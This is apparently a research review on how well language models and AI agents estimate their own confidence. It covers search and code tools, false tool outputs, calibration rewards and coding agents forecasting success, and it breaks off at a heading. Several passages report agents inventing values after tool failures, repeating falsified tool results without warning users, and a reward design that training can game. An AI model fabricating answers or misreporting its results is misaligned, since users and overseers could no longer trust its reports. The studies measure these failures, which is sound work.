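Newer OpenAI models have often been better calibrated than older ones. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that when GPT-4 gave an option on US medical licensing questions a probability of about 0.96, it was right 93% of the time, compared with 55% for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability. In the table above, GPT-5 is also better calibrated than GPT-4o. But GPT-5-mini's errors on text labelling were large, and the heavy saturation in GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro described earlier shows that newer models do not necessarily use the scale more finely.

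Other model families look worse on hard factual questions. Matta and colleagues tested several more models on 200 SimpleQA questions each. The root-mean-square error of stated confidence was 0.944 for Gemma 3 27B, 0.817 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 0.806 for Qwen3 14B and 0.431 for Llama 3.3 70B. Llama 3.2 3B had a perfect score of 0.000, apparently because it got every question wrong and gave each answer a confidence of zero. Hu and colleagues note that strong models answer only around half of SimpleQA correctly, and that every model tested in the benchmark's original study was more confident than accurate.

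Size matters less than the 2022 results suggested. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* finds that base models with a billion parameters or fewer are well calibrated when their sampled answers are grouped by meaning. The difference from the 2022 results may come from the question format, since a small model can have some knowledge of a subject and still handle lettered options badly. In the image study by Seifi and colleagues, the average AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.75 across the twelve models and from 0.59 to 0.74 across the estimation methods, so for ranking answers the choice of method mattered at least as much as the choice of model. The clearest benefit of size was in P(True). Larger models can even be less steady. In the Llama family, rephrasing a question changed the consistency score more at 70 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

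Reasoning before answering has mixed effects. Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that it did not improve stated confidence. When Matta and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompts of Llama 3 8B, the calibration error of its consistency score fell from 0.271 to 0.212, and the product rule improved more. Developers usually train models to reason with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. Hu and colleagues name this as a cause of poor calibration, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a known answer and an honest "I don't know" gets nothing. The Qwen model that said it was nearly certain of almost every SimpleQA answer was a reasoning model.

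## 2025 to 2026: What web search and code execution do to confidence

Web search and code execution give a model evidence that it lacks when it answers from memory, but early results suggested that web search made models worse at judging their own answers. In April 2025, OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of questions whose short answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. *BrowseComp-ZH* (Zhou, Leon and colleagues, 2025) followed later that month with 289 questions of the same kind for the Chinese web. In both benchmarks, the model gives a confidence between 0% and 100% along with its answer.

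On the Chinese questions, eight of the nine search products had calibration errors between 37% and 66%. Perplexity's research mode answered 22.6% of the questions correctly and had an error of 53%. The ninth product, OpenAI's Deep Research, answered 42.9% correctly and had an error of 9%. But OpenAI had reported a very large calibration error for the same product on the English BrowseComp.

Grading may explain part of that difference. The BrowseComp grading prompt, which Zhou and colleagues reused, records a confidence of 100% when a response doesn't give one, so a product that often omits the number is often graded as fully certain. For the Chinese test, people operated the search products by hand and copied out the answers, because the products often ignored the requested format. If the two teams treated missing confidence numbers differently, the same system could get very different errors.

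Zhou and colleagues concluded, as OpenAI had, that adding search makes calibration worse. Their example is DeepSeek-R1, whose calibration error rose from 59% to 65% with search, while its accuracy fell from 23.2% to 7.6%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was the sum of its accuracy and its calibration error, or about 82% without search and 73% with it. So the model probably became less confident with search, but its calibration got worse because its accuracy fell by more. DeepSeek's standard search product had a lower calibration error (66%) than DeepSeek-V3 (72%), the model it presumably ran on.

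### Newer models and better search engines

The accuracy figures from 2025 are out of date. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 answers 84.4% of BrowseComp correctly. The paper introduces a harder test of 300 questions about Korea, in which all the models used the same search engine and could run at most ten searches per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
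|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.3% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6% |

GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were about equally accurate, but GPT-5.4-mini's calibration error was twice as large. GPT-5.5 was by far the most accurate model, yet its calibration error was larger than that of three others. Hard questions and a bad search tool therefore do not fully explain large calibration errors in browsing.

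The search tool does matter, though. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents so that the same model can be tested with different search engines. One engine, BM25, matches keywords, and another, Qwen3-Embed-8B, compares meanings. When GPT-4.1 used Qwen3-Embed-8B instead of BM25, its accuracy rose from 14.6% to 35.4% and its calibration error fell from 69.0% to 54.7%. The same change raised the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from 49.3% to 63.5%, but its calibration error also rose, from 12.6% to 16.8%. A calibration figure for a browsing agent therefore applies only to the combination of model and search engine that was tested.

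### Low confidence as a reason to start again

A badly calibrated confidence score can still rank answers well. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li et al., 2025) tested this on BrowseComp with two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1. The agents searched the web, read pages and gave a final answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. When confidence was between 90 and 94, the better model was right only 53.33% of the time. But accuracy was near zero when confidence was below 70, and more than double the overall average when it was above 95.

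This makes the confidence score useful for deciding when to try again. Ou and colleagues had the agent answer a question, accepted the answer if its confidence reached a threshold, and otherwise started a new attempt. If none of ten attempts reached the threshold, the system returned the answer with the highest confidence. They used a separate set of questions to find the lowest threshold above which accuracy beat the average by at least a set percentage. If the average accuracy was 30% and the required improvement was 20%, for example, answers above the threshold had to be right at least 36% of the time. The procedure depends only on the order of the confidence values, so overconfidence doesn't harm it.

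With one attempt per question, gpt-oss-120b answered 33.8% of BrowseComp correctly. Restarting from scratch after a low-confidence answer raised this to 52.1%, with an average of 3.76 attempts. The best variant, which listed the earlier answers and told the agent to find a different one, reached 54.5%. A majority vote over ten attempts, more than twice as many, reached 47.5%. DeepSeek-V3.1 improved less, from 29.5% to 41.8%, and on the Chinese questions the majority vote slightly outperformed every confidence-based method for that model.

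In 70.3% of cases, at least one of gpt-oss-120b's ten attempts was correct, so a perfect ranking would have raised accuracy by another 16 percentage points. The harness may also have contributed to the overconfidence, since its system prompt instructed the agent to assume that every question has an answer and never to report that it couldn't find one.

### Search on questions that do not require it

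Benchmarks like BrowseComp can't separate the effect of search from how hard the search is. Kale (2025) used simpler questions in *Look It Up*. The revised version of August 2026 has 783 questions about facts settled before the models' training data ended, such as who held an office in a given year. Four commercial models answered each question twice, once with their built-in web search off and once with it on, and gave a confidence from 0 to 1 each time. With search on, they could search up to twice but didn't have to.

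Search made all four models much more accurate, and all four had a higher ECE. Kale's explanation is that access to search makes them overconfident. The accuracies in the same paper contradict this. Confidence can't be higher than 1, so a group of answers with a success rate of 0.8 can be overconfident by at most 0.2. Summed over all the bins, overconfidence can add no more to the ECE than the overall failure rate:

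$$\sum_{b:\ \mathrm{conf}(I_b)>\mathrm{acc}(I_b)}\frac{|I_b|}{n}\big(\mathrm{conf}(I_b)-\mathrm{acc}(I_b)\big)\ \le\ \sum_b\frac{|I_b|}{n}\big(1-\mathrm{acc}(I_b)\big)=1-\bar y .$$

The last column gives this limit for the answers with search on.

| Model | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | ECE, search off | ECE, search on | Most that overconfidence could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
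| GPT-5-mini | 0.523 | 0.846 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.154 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.414 | 0.747 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.253 |
| GPT-5 | 0.755 | 0.907 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.093 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.731 | 0.868 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.132 |

Every model's ECE is above the limit, although the excess for Claude Haiku 4.5 is small enough to be due to rounding. If the figures for GPT-5-mini are right, at least 0.116 of its ECE of 0.27 must come from answers in which it was underconfident.

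Another possibility is that Kale calculated the ECE only on the questions for which the model chose to search, which were probably harder. This would bring the other three models within or very close to the limit, but not GPT-5-mini. It searched on 607 questions and got 143 of them wrong, so its limit would be 0.236. The paper's counts also contradict each other. They include 418 questions that GPT-5 got wrong with search off, but an accuracy of 75.5% on 783 questions allows only about 192 wrong answers.

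The Brier scores have a similar problem. A squared gap between confidence and success rate is never larger than the gap itself, so by Murphy's formula the Brier score can't be much higher than the ECE plus $\bar y(1-\bar y)$. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with search on, that sum is about 0.32, but Kale reports a Brier score of 0.41.

These results therefore don't show that search causes overconfidence. It may well cause underconfidence instead. If a model gives a confidence of 0.5 when recalling a fact from memory and still gives 0.5 after looking it up, but search raises its accuracy to 0.85, the ECE goes up because the confidence is now too low. Comparing mean confidence with search off and on would show which happened, but the paper's tables don't include it.

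The number of searches may help indicate whether an answer is correct. For Claude Haiku 4.5, whose counts are consistent with each other, 78% of answers were correct after one search but only 35% after two. When the model searched twice, the first search had usually failed to find the answer. A harness can count searches without querying the model.

### Search raises confidence in wrong answers, and code lowers it

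Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, asked whether the effect depends on the tool. They tested Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model with 3 billion parameters, in three ways:

1. In direct prompting, the model answered from memory.
2. In prompted tool use, it received instructions for calling a tool, with no further training.
3. In trained tool use, it had first practised with the tool through reinforcement learning, with rewards for correct answers.

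The tool was a search engine when the questions were factual and a Python interpreter when they were mathematical. The factual questions came from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. The mathematics problems came from MATH-500 and from AIME, a difficult American school competition.

To measure overconfidence, they averaged the model's confidence on the questions it got wrong in all three settings. Because these questions are the same in each setting, a change in accuracy doesn't change which mistakes are counted. Each cell below gives accuracy on the full test, then mean confidence on those wrong answers.

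| Test | Tool | Direct prompting | Prompted tool use | Trained tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | search | 15.5% / 0.879 | 34.3% / 0.901 | 43.1% / 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | search | 18.7% / 0.859 | 22.4% / 0.911 | 27.4% / 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | code | 12.2% / 0.968 | 4.4% / 0.915 | 18.2% / 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | code | 15.7% / 0.968 | 5.8% / 0.904 | 19.8% / 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | code | 63.4% / 0.971 | 48.6% / 0.913 | 77.0% / 0.890 |

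On every test, confidence in wrong answers rose with web search and fell with code execution. The differences between direct prompting and trained tool use were statistically significant.

Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. A faulty program often crashes or returns an error message, which gives the model a sign that something is wrong. A search engine nearly always returns pages, whether or not they answer the question. These pages often share words with the question, so they look like evidence even when they aren't. The researchers also suggest that searching itself makes the model more certain, as if it had researched the question thoroughly.

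The explanation is plausible, but this experiment can't establish it. The experiment tested search on factual questions and code execution on mathematics, so the difference could come from the tasks rather than the tools. A fairer test would use both tools on the same questions. Confidence on the mathematics problems also started at about 0.97, which left almost no room for it to rise.

Training also accounts for much of the change. On Natural Questions, confidence rose by 0.022 when the model had access to search and by another 0.047 after reinforcement learning. The training rewarded only correct answers in the required format, which can encourage a model to sound certain whatever tool it uses. But this doesn't explain the results for code, where confidence on AIME and MATH-500 fell further after training.

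When the model received instructions for using code but no training, its accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 12.2% to 4.4%. Its confidence may have been lower in that setting because the model is small and struggled to write working programs. This explanation would still fit the idea that error messages reduce confidence, but the result is hardly an example of a tool helping a model check its work.

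Looking only at wrong answers can also mislead, because a model could do better on this measure just by lowering its confidence in every answer, right or wrong. Code reduced the model's confidence in its mistakes, but the mean was still very high, at 0.868, and the model was not well calibrated. After training with code, it had an ECE of 0.692 on AIME 2024, compared with 0.528 for the search agent on Natural Questions.

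Xuan and colleagues expect most other tools to fall somewhere between search and code. Database queries and calculators fit this description. It's less clear where customer-service tools belong, such as one that issues a refund, because they change records instead of supplying evidence or checking a calculation.

### When the tool returns something false

If error messages are what keep confidence down, code that runs smoothly but returns the wrong result should be no safer than search. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) created this situation in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. They tested 14 models with a search engine, a code interpreter and a sub-agent, which is a second language model that summarizes documents for the first. They let each tool work normally and then altered what it returned. For instance, they replaced the name of the current German chancellor in the search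 results with that of a former one. When a program ran successfully, they multiplied or divided every number in its output by a factor between about 1.01 and 2, and in half of the problems they also reversed the sign.

The agents gave the false information as their final answer in 68.0% of the search cases, 40.1% of the sub-agent cases and 35.5% of the code cases. Many of these were questions the model could answer correctly without the tool, and on those the false result still replaced the right answer in 56.4% of the search cases and 33.5% of the code cases. The GPT models were especially likely to repeat false code results. They solved 85% to 94% of the arithmetic problems unaided but repeated a false result on 49% to 60% of the problems they could solve. In a smaller search test, four stronger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also repeated about half of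 the false answers.

Agents trust code less than search, but the gap is smaller than a sharp division between the two tools would suggest, and it depends on how the result reaches the model. Six models accepted 40.2% of the false numbers when they came from the code interpreter, but 1.8% when the same output appeared in a message from the user. For search results, the rates were nearly equal, at 75.4% and 77.4%. The settings differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to the tool, so the source of the number may not be the only cause of the difference.

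When two Qwen reasoning models gave a false result from code as their answer, their written reasoning mentioned the conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that repeated a false search or code result included a warning to the user. A confidence estimate that used the reasoning as well as the final answer could have flagged many of these cases.

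Yang and colleagues also labelled search results with a reliability score and told the models to take it into account. The score had very little effect. Six models accepted 71.5% of the false answers when it was 0.10 and 73.7% when it was 0.95. This is worrying for anyone who plans to pass confidence estimates between parts of an agent, because even a correct estimate is useless if it doesn't affect what the receiving model does.

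Two more experiments support the view that an explicit failure signal matters more than the type of tool. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that when a tool call didn't return the value an agent needed, the agent made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. When the tool's response included a clear failure message, agents reported the failure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found a similar pattern after injecting faults into tools. Agents usually admitted failure when a tool denied access outright, but they made up answers in as many as 38% of cases when it returned partial data. Most of these fabrications happened when the agent first received the faulty data and didn't notice the problem, before any retry.

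These studies concern what agents tell the user, and none of the results above includes a confidence estimate. The closest experiment that does is *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program looks up passages and puts them in the model's prompt. The model received one passage with the correct answer, either alone or with two unhelpful ones that Gemini 2.5 Pro had written. The unhelpful passages either supported a wrong answer, covered the right topic without answering the question, or were unrelated to it.

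Passages that supported a wrong answer harmed the confidence estimates most. Averaged over two sets of questions, they raised the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 31.6% and that of a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size by 35.1%. The AUROC fell by 9.1% and 16.1%, respectively. Mean confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone, even though the passages in the prompt now contradicted each other. Irrelevant passages made the models more confident and lowered the AUROC almost as much as passages that supported a wrong answer.

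The last result may matter most in practice, because search engines often return irrelevant pages. It also supports the suggestion that the mere presence of retrieved text makes a model more certain. However, the evidence comes from small models, and the passages were placed in the prompt rather than returned by a tool. Yang and colleagues' comparison suggests that this difference may not matter for search. It could matter a great deal for code, and it would be useful to run an experiment that falsifies the output of code and records the agent's confidence.

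### Training agents to give honest estimates

Xuan and colleagues replaced the usual reward for correct answers with one that also depends on the stated confidence. They started from a formula that earlier researchers had used for single answers, which subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward for a correct answer. With $Y$ for the outcome (1 or 0) and $q$ for the stated confidence,

$$R=Y-\lambda(q-Y)^2 .$$

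With $\lambda=1$, a correct answer with a confidence of 0 earns a reward of 0, and so does a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The model can therefore avoid every penalty by giving wrong answers and admitting that they are wrong. To prevent this, Xuan and colleagues proposed a reward that keeps correct and wrong answers apart:

$$R=\begin{cases}1+\beta_1\big(1-(1-q)^2\big) & \text{if the answer is correct,}\\[2pt] -\beta_2\,q^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

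The reward is now at least 1 for a correct answer and at most 0 for a wrong one. Higher confidence increases both the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for a wrong one.

Whether this encourages honesty depends on the two weights. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being correct, the confidence that earns the highest expected reward is

$$q^*=\frac{\beta_1p}{\beta_1p+\beta_2(1-p)} .$$

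When the weights are equal, this is $p$, so the model does best by outputting the true probability. If $\beta_2$ is twice as large as $\beta_1$, a model with a 60% chance of being right does best by outputting 43%.

With equal weights, the new reward equals the earlier formula with $\lambda=\beta/(1+\beta)$, multiplied by $1+\beta$, so the two are more similar than they look. For example, $\beta=1/2$ corresponds to $\lambda=1/3$, which Xuan and colleagues tested separately and which also scores correct answers above wrong ones. This similarity may be why the results for the two were often close.

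The search agents were trained on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. They were not trained on SimpleQA Verified, a filtered set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the results for the 3-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Natural Questions: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | SimpleQA Verified: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for correctness only | 43.1% | 0.528 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.610 | 0.702 |
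| Same, with temperature set to 1.5 | 43.1% | 0.500 | 0.600 | 34.8% | 0.583 | 0.702 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda=1$ | 22.3% | 0.091 | 0.941 | 21.2% | 0.027 | 0.983 |
| Brier penalty, $\lambda=1/3$ | 44.5% | 0.307 | 0.677 | 35.8% | 0.203 | 0.740 |
| New reward | 45.5% | 0.303 | 0.699 | 36.6% | 0.192 | 0.763 |

The row for $\lambda=1$ has by far the best confidence estimates and by far the worst accuracy. The model had learned to give up on many questions it could have answered. Someone who looked only at ECE and AUROC would choose this agent, although on Natural Questions it answers barely half as many questions as the others.

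The new reward improved calibration in this model without reducing accuracy, and results were similar for two larger models. On Natural Questions, the ECE of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fell from 0.363 to 0.238, while its accuracy rose from 61.1% to 69.3%. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, the ECE fell from 0.452 to 0.272 and accuracy hardly changed.

The comparison with temperature scaling favours the new method, because Xuan and colleagues fixed the temperature at 1.5 instead of fitting it to labelled answers. A fitted recalibration would probably have reduced the ECE much further. The increase in AUROC from 0.600 to 0.699 is better evidence for the method, because order-preserving recalibration could not have produced it. That increase is worthwhile, but the agent still often assigns higher confidence to a wrong answer than to a right one.

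A better search engine can reduce the ECE almost as much as training with the new reward did. When Xuan and colleagues replaced the old copy of Wikipedia with live web search, the 3-billion-parameter agent trained only for correctness improved from 34.8% to 76.2% accuracy on SimpleQA Verified. Its ECE fell from 0.610 to about 0.21, close to the 0.192 that the new reward achieved with the old search engine. An agent that is nearly always certain becomes better calibrated when it is right more often. With live search, the agents trained with the new reward were still better calibrated than the others, so the two improvements can be combined.

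Liu and colleagues used a different kind of training for models that receive retrieved passages. They had the model assess each passage before answering, then trained it on about 2,000 of its own responses that followed a set of rules. This improved ECE by 10.9% on tests similar to the training data and by 8.0% on others. Under one of the rules, the model should rely on its own knowledge when the passages include false claims that contradict the correct ones. This makes sense for settled facts but could be harmful for recent events, where the model's knowledge is out of date and a passage that contradicts it may well be right.

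For agents that use code, Xuan and colleagues' new reward lowered the ECE on MATH-500 from 0.151 to 0.057. On the harder problems of AIME 2024, it lowered the ECE only from 0.692 to 0.573, and the AUROC rose from 0.489 to 0.548. Even after training, the agent's confidence was barely better than chance at separating its correct solutions to the AIME problems from its mistakes.

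## December 2025 to February 2026: Coding agents forecast their own success

A coding agent can take dozens of steps on a repair before anyone knows whether the repair works. If the agent could forecast its own success, a user could rely on the forecast to decide whether to start the job, let it continue or check the result. Such forecasts are convenient to test in programming because hidden tests show whether the code works. Two groups of researchers collected forecasts from coding agents in the winter of 2025–26, and both found strong overconfidence. In one study Claude models became more confident as they worked, but in the other confidence fell.

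### Forecasts before writing any code

A December 2025 study began with BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 tasks that each require writing a Python function. The researchers showed each task to models from the Claude, GPT and Llama families and asked for the probability of solving it in a single attempt. They told the models not to solve the problem yet and warned that failing after predicting success would be a "very costly mistake". They then asked for the function in a separate prompt.

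Every model was overconfident, though most did better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to succeed. The more capable Claude models made better forecasts. The GPT and Llama families showed no such trend, although the researchers had expected newer and stronger models to do much better.

The researchers switched off hidden reasoning for these forecasts and in their next experiment, because a model that can reason privately might solve such a short task before forecasting.

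### Contracts with a penalty for failure

In the next experiment, a model could gain or lose money by acting on its forecasts. It was offered nine contracts in a row, each for one BigCodeBench task. It could decline a contract or accept it, gaining a dollar if its code was correct and losing a dollar if it was incorrect. It learned the result after each contract it accepted.

The researchers drew the contracts from 271 tasks that all the models had solved and 193 that all had failed. They built one sequence for each of the $2^9=512$ orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so exactly half of all the contracts were winnable. On average, a model makes no profit by accepting every contract or by declining every contract, while perfect choices earn $4.50 per sequence. Lower confidence therefore raises average profit only if the forecasts are lower for the unsolvable tasks than for the solvable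 ones.

All the models stayed overconfident, even after repeated failures. Some, especially Claude models, lowered their forecasts substantially and made much better decisions. More capable models tended to learn more, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Claude Sonnet model. The design also limited what the models could learn. A declined contract gave no feedback, and because every order appeared once, earlier results gave no information about the next task beyond the overall success rate of one half.

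The researchers also checked whether the models acted on their forecasts. For each level of profit $w$, they looked for the threshold $p_T(w)$ that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. A rational decision-maker at the threshold is indifferent between the two choices, so if $u$ measures how much it values each level of profit,

$$p_T(w)\,u(w+1)+\big(1-p_T(w)\big)\,u(w-1)=u(w).$$

Suppose a model with no profit so far accepts only contracts that it thinks have at least a 70% chance of success. If we set its utility for profit to $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, then $u(-1)=-0.7/0.3\approx-2.3$, so losing a dollar matters about 2.3 times as much as earning one. A risk-neutral decision-maker would use a threshold of 50%.

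Thresholds of this kind accounted for nearly all the decisions, and all the models were risk-averse. A modest fall in confidence could therefore greatly reduce the number of contracts a model accepted. The researchers conclude that the decisions were roughly rational and that the losses came from forecasts that were too high.

That conclusion seems reasonable as a description of the models' behaviour, but it is less well supported as a claim about what they believed. Each model wrote its forecast and then its decision on the same line, so the decision may simply have followed from the number. The prompt also urged models to decline any contract they were not confident about, which could explain some of the caution.

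### Forecasts after every tool call

For longer tasks, the researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real issues from open-source Python projects. The agents worked on 499 of them, with up to 70 tool calls per issue. After every call, the agent received a status message with the number of calls used and a request for the probability of resolving the issue. The researchers told the models that the accuracy of these estimates mattered more than success at the task. They asked one more question after the agent submitted its work.

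All the models were overconfident, and several of the strongest became more so as they worked. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, substantially reduced its overconfidence. Models with reasoning switched on did no better than the others in calibration or discrimination, and sometimes did worse.

The Claude Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on issues they went on to resolve and more slowly on issues they failed to resolve. At first this widened the gap in confidence between the two groups and raised the AUROC. Later, confidence on the unresolved issues caught up, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Several Sonnet models distinguished successes from failures significantly better when asked again after submitting their work. The AUROC of the OpenAI models increased over the run, except for GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning.

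Averages at later steps are harder to interpret because when an agent finished before its 70th call, the researchers carried its last forecast forward to all the remaining steps. The average at step 60 therefore includes both agents still working and agents that submitted much earlier, whose last forecasts were presumably high.

### Forecasts by a separate assessor

In February 2026, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues had a second agent make the forecasts (*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*). It used the same underlying model as the agent doing the work but had its own prompt and conversation. The researchers tested GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on 100 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark on which the changes average 107 lines across about four files.

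The assessor could read files and search the code but not run the tests. Before the run, it had only the task and the repository. During the run, it had the record of the first 25%, 50% or 75% of the steps. After the run, it had the finished patch and either an ordinary review prompt or a prompt to look for bugs. Each cell gives the mean forecast, then the AUROC.

| When the assessor forecast | GPT-5.2-Codex (35% succeeded) | Gemini 3 Pro (22%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (27%) |
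|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.99 / 0.53 | 0.64 / 0.64 |
| At 25% | 0.67 / 0.53 | 0.87 / 0.49 | 0.58 / 0.62 |
| At 50% | 0.63 / 0.51 | 0.80 / 0.64 | 0.37 / 0.52 |
| At 75% | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.17 / 0.52 |
| After, ordinary review | 0.73 / 0.58 | 0.77 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.55 |
| After, looking for bugs | 0.61 / 0.55 | 0.62 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.64 |

After an ordinary review of the finished patch, GPT-5.2-Codex forecast a 73% success rate but achieved 35%. Gemini 3 Pro forecast 77% and achieved 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 forecast 61% and achieved 27%. Across all models and methods, 62% of the forecasts for failed tasks put the probability of success at 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of the forecasts for successful tasks put it below 0.3.

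Nearly all of Gemini's forecasts must have been close to 0 or 1, because its Brier score of 0.65 would otherwise be impossible given its success rate and lack of ranking skill. It apparently rated about three quarters of its patches almost certain to succeed and the rest almost certain to fail, and the two groups succeeded about equally often.

A user who knew each model's average success rate could have made better forecasts than the assessors by assigning that rate to every task. This produces a Brier score, where lower is better, of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The assessors' best scores, from forecasts made before or after the work, were 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

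The changes over the run are a failure in their own right. If each forecast $c_t$ is the true probability of success given the history $h_t$, its average over all tasks must be the same at every checkpoint:

$$\mathbb E[c_t]=\mathbb E\big[\Pr(Y=1\mid h_t)\big]=\Pr(Y=1).$$

Individual forecasts should change as evidence arrives, but the rises and falls should cancel out. Claude's average forecast should have been 0.27 throughout. Instead, it fell from 0.64 to 0.17, then rose to 0.61 when the assessor saw the finished patch.

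Kaddour and colleagues call the decline "cold feet". Confidence fell in 97% of Claude's runs and 71% of GPT's, by about the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. The size of Claude's drop was weakly related to the outcome, but in the wrong direction, with confidence falling by 0.46 on successes and 0.38 on failures. They describe this doubt as uninformative, but Gemini may be an exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, although that estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only 22 successes.

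### Whether seeing the patch makes the forecast worse

For all three models, the AUROC was higher for estimates made before the work than for those made after an ordinary review of the patch, even though the later assessor had the same information plus the patch itself. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that this is due to anchoring, in which a plausible-looking patch draws the assessor's attention to what it contains and away from what could go wrong.

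One task asked for a new dark-mode option in the web browser qutebrowser. Before work began, the assessor gave a 45% chance of success. The main risk it identified was having to find the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software the browser is built on, without outside documentation. After seeing the patch, the assessor described its logic as apparently sound and raised the forecast to 82%, but the patch failed.

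The example illustrates the idea well, but the results don't establish it. For GPT, the 95% interval for the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. For Claude, it was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. The intervals overlap heavily, and none of the differences is statistically significant. The AUROC was higher before the work for all three models, but chance alone would produce that pattern one time in eight even if the comparisons were independent, and these used the same tasks. The preprint says that earlier assessment "tends to" discriminate better, but Kaddour and colleagues' abstract for ICLR, a machine-learning conference, states the result without that qualification.

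*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs in which agents often attempted the same issue several times. Attempts at the same issue usually ended the same way, with a correlation of 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the model and harness. An assessor who can judge an issue's difficulty therefore has much of the relevant information before the work starts, which explains why an early forecast could be nearly as good as a later one. If the later forecast really was worse, anchoring or something like it would still be needed to explain why.

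### Asking the assessor to find bugs

The bug-finding prompt tells the reviewer to explore the code, search for overlooked cases and gaps, and report them before giving a probability. In one task, an agent had to make a book identifier available in the search results of OpenLibrary, an online catalogue. Its patch added one line to the list of fields that the program fetches. The patch failed, but the ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that a later function would still leave the field out of the output.

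Across the 100 tasks, this prompt lowered the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also took nearly twice as many steps and cost $0.52 per task instead of $0.23.

When an assessor is badly overconfident, anything that lowers its forecasts will also reduce its ECE, even if it has found no bugs. Kaddour and colleagues therefore measured the drop in forecasts separately for successful and failed patches.

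| Model | Fall on successful patches | Fall on failed patches | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.09 |

For GPT, the prompt simply lowered every forecast by a similar amount. Recalibration did this better and without the extra cost. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from raw confidence to observed success, reduced the ECE of GPT's ordinary reviews to 0.01. An ECE that low is unlikely to hold on new tasks, since chance alone moves the success rate of 100 tasks by about five percentage points. Because the ordinary reviews ranked patches poorly, the recalibrated forecasts must mostly have been near 35%, like the constant 0.4 in the ten-task example.

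For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as one would expect if the assessor was finding real bugs. Their AUROC also rose. Neither difference is significant on its own, so this promising result needs a larger test. Even with the bug-finding prompt, assessors across the three models rated 45% of the failed patches at 0.7 or higher, down from 72%.

Kaddour and colleagues also tried combining the forecasts made before and after the work. Taking the lower of the two reduced the ECE from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude. Taking the higher gave both models their best AUROC in the study, 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude, but also the worst calibration. The samples are small, so it is hard to say which combination, if any, would help on other tasks.

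### When all three models agree

Agreement among the models was not a reliable check on their forecasts. Before work began, the three models agreed on 87% of tasks about whether the outcome would be success or failure, with 50% as the dividing line. Only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

Agreement between the models mostly reflected their shared overconfidence. Their average forecasts before the work were between 64% and 99%, so when they agreed, they nearly always predicted success, which was rare. Agreement between models adds information only if they make different mistakes.

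With the bug-finding prompt, agreement fell to 44% of tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct, which is still worse than a coin toss. Kaddour and colleagues interpret this as productive disagreement. However, the assessors given this prompt had also seen the finished patch, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompt. Lower forecasts would also make shared predictions more accurate, because most of the tasks end in failure.

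### Why confidence rose in one study and fell in the other

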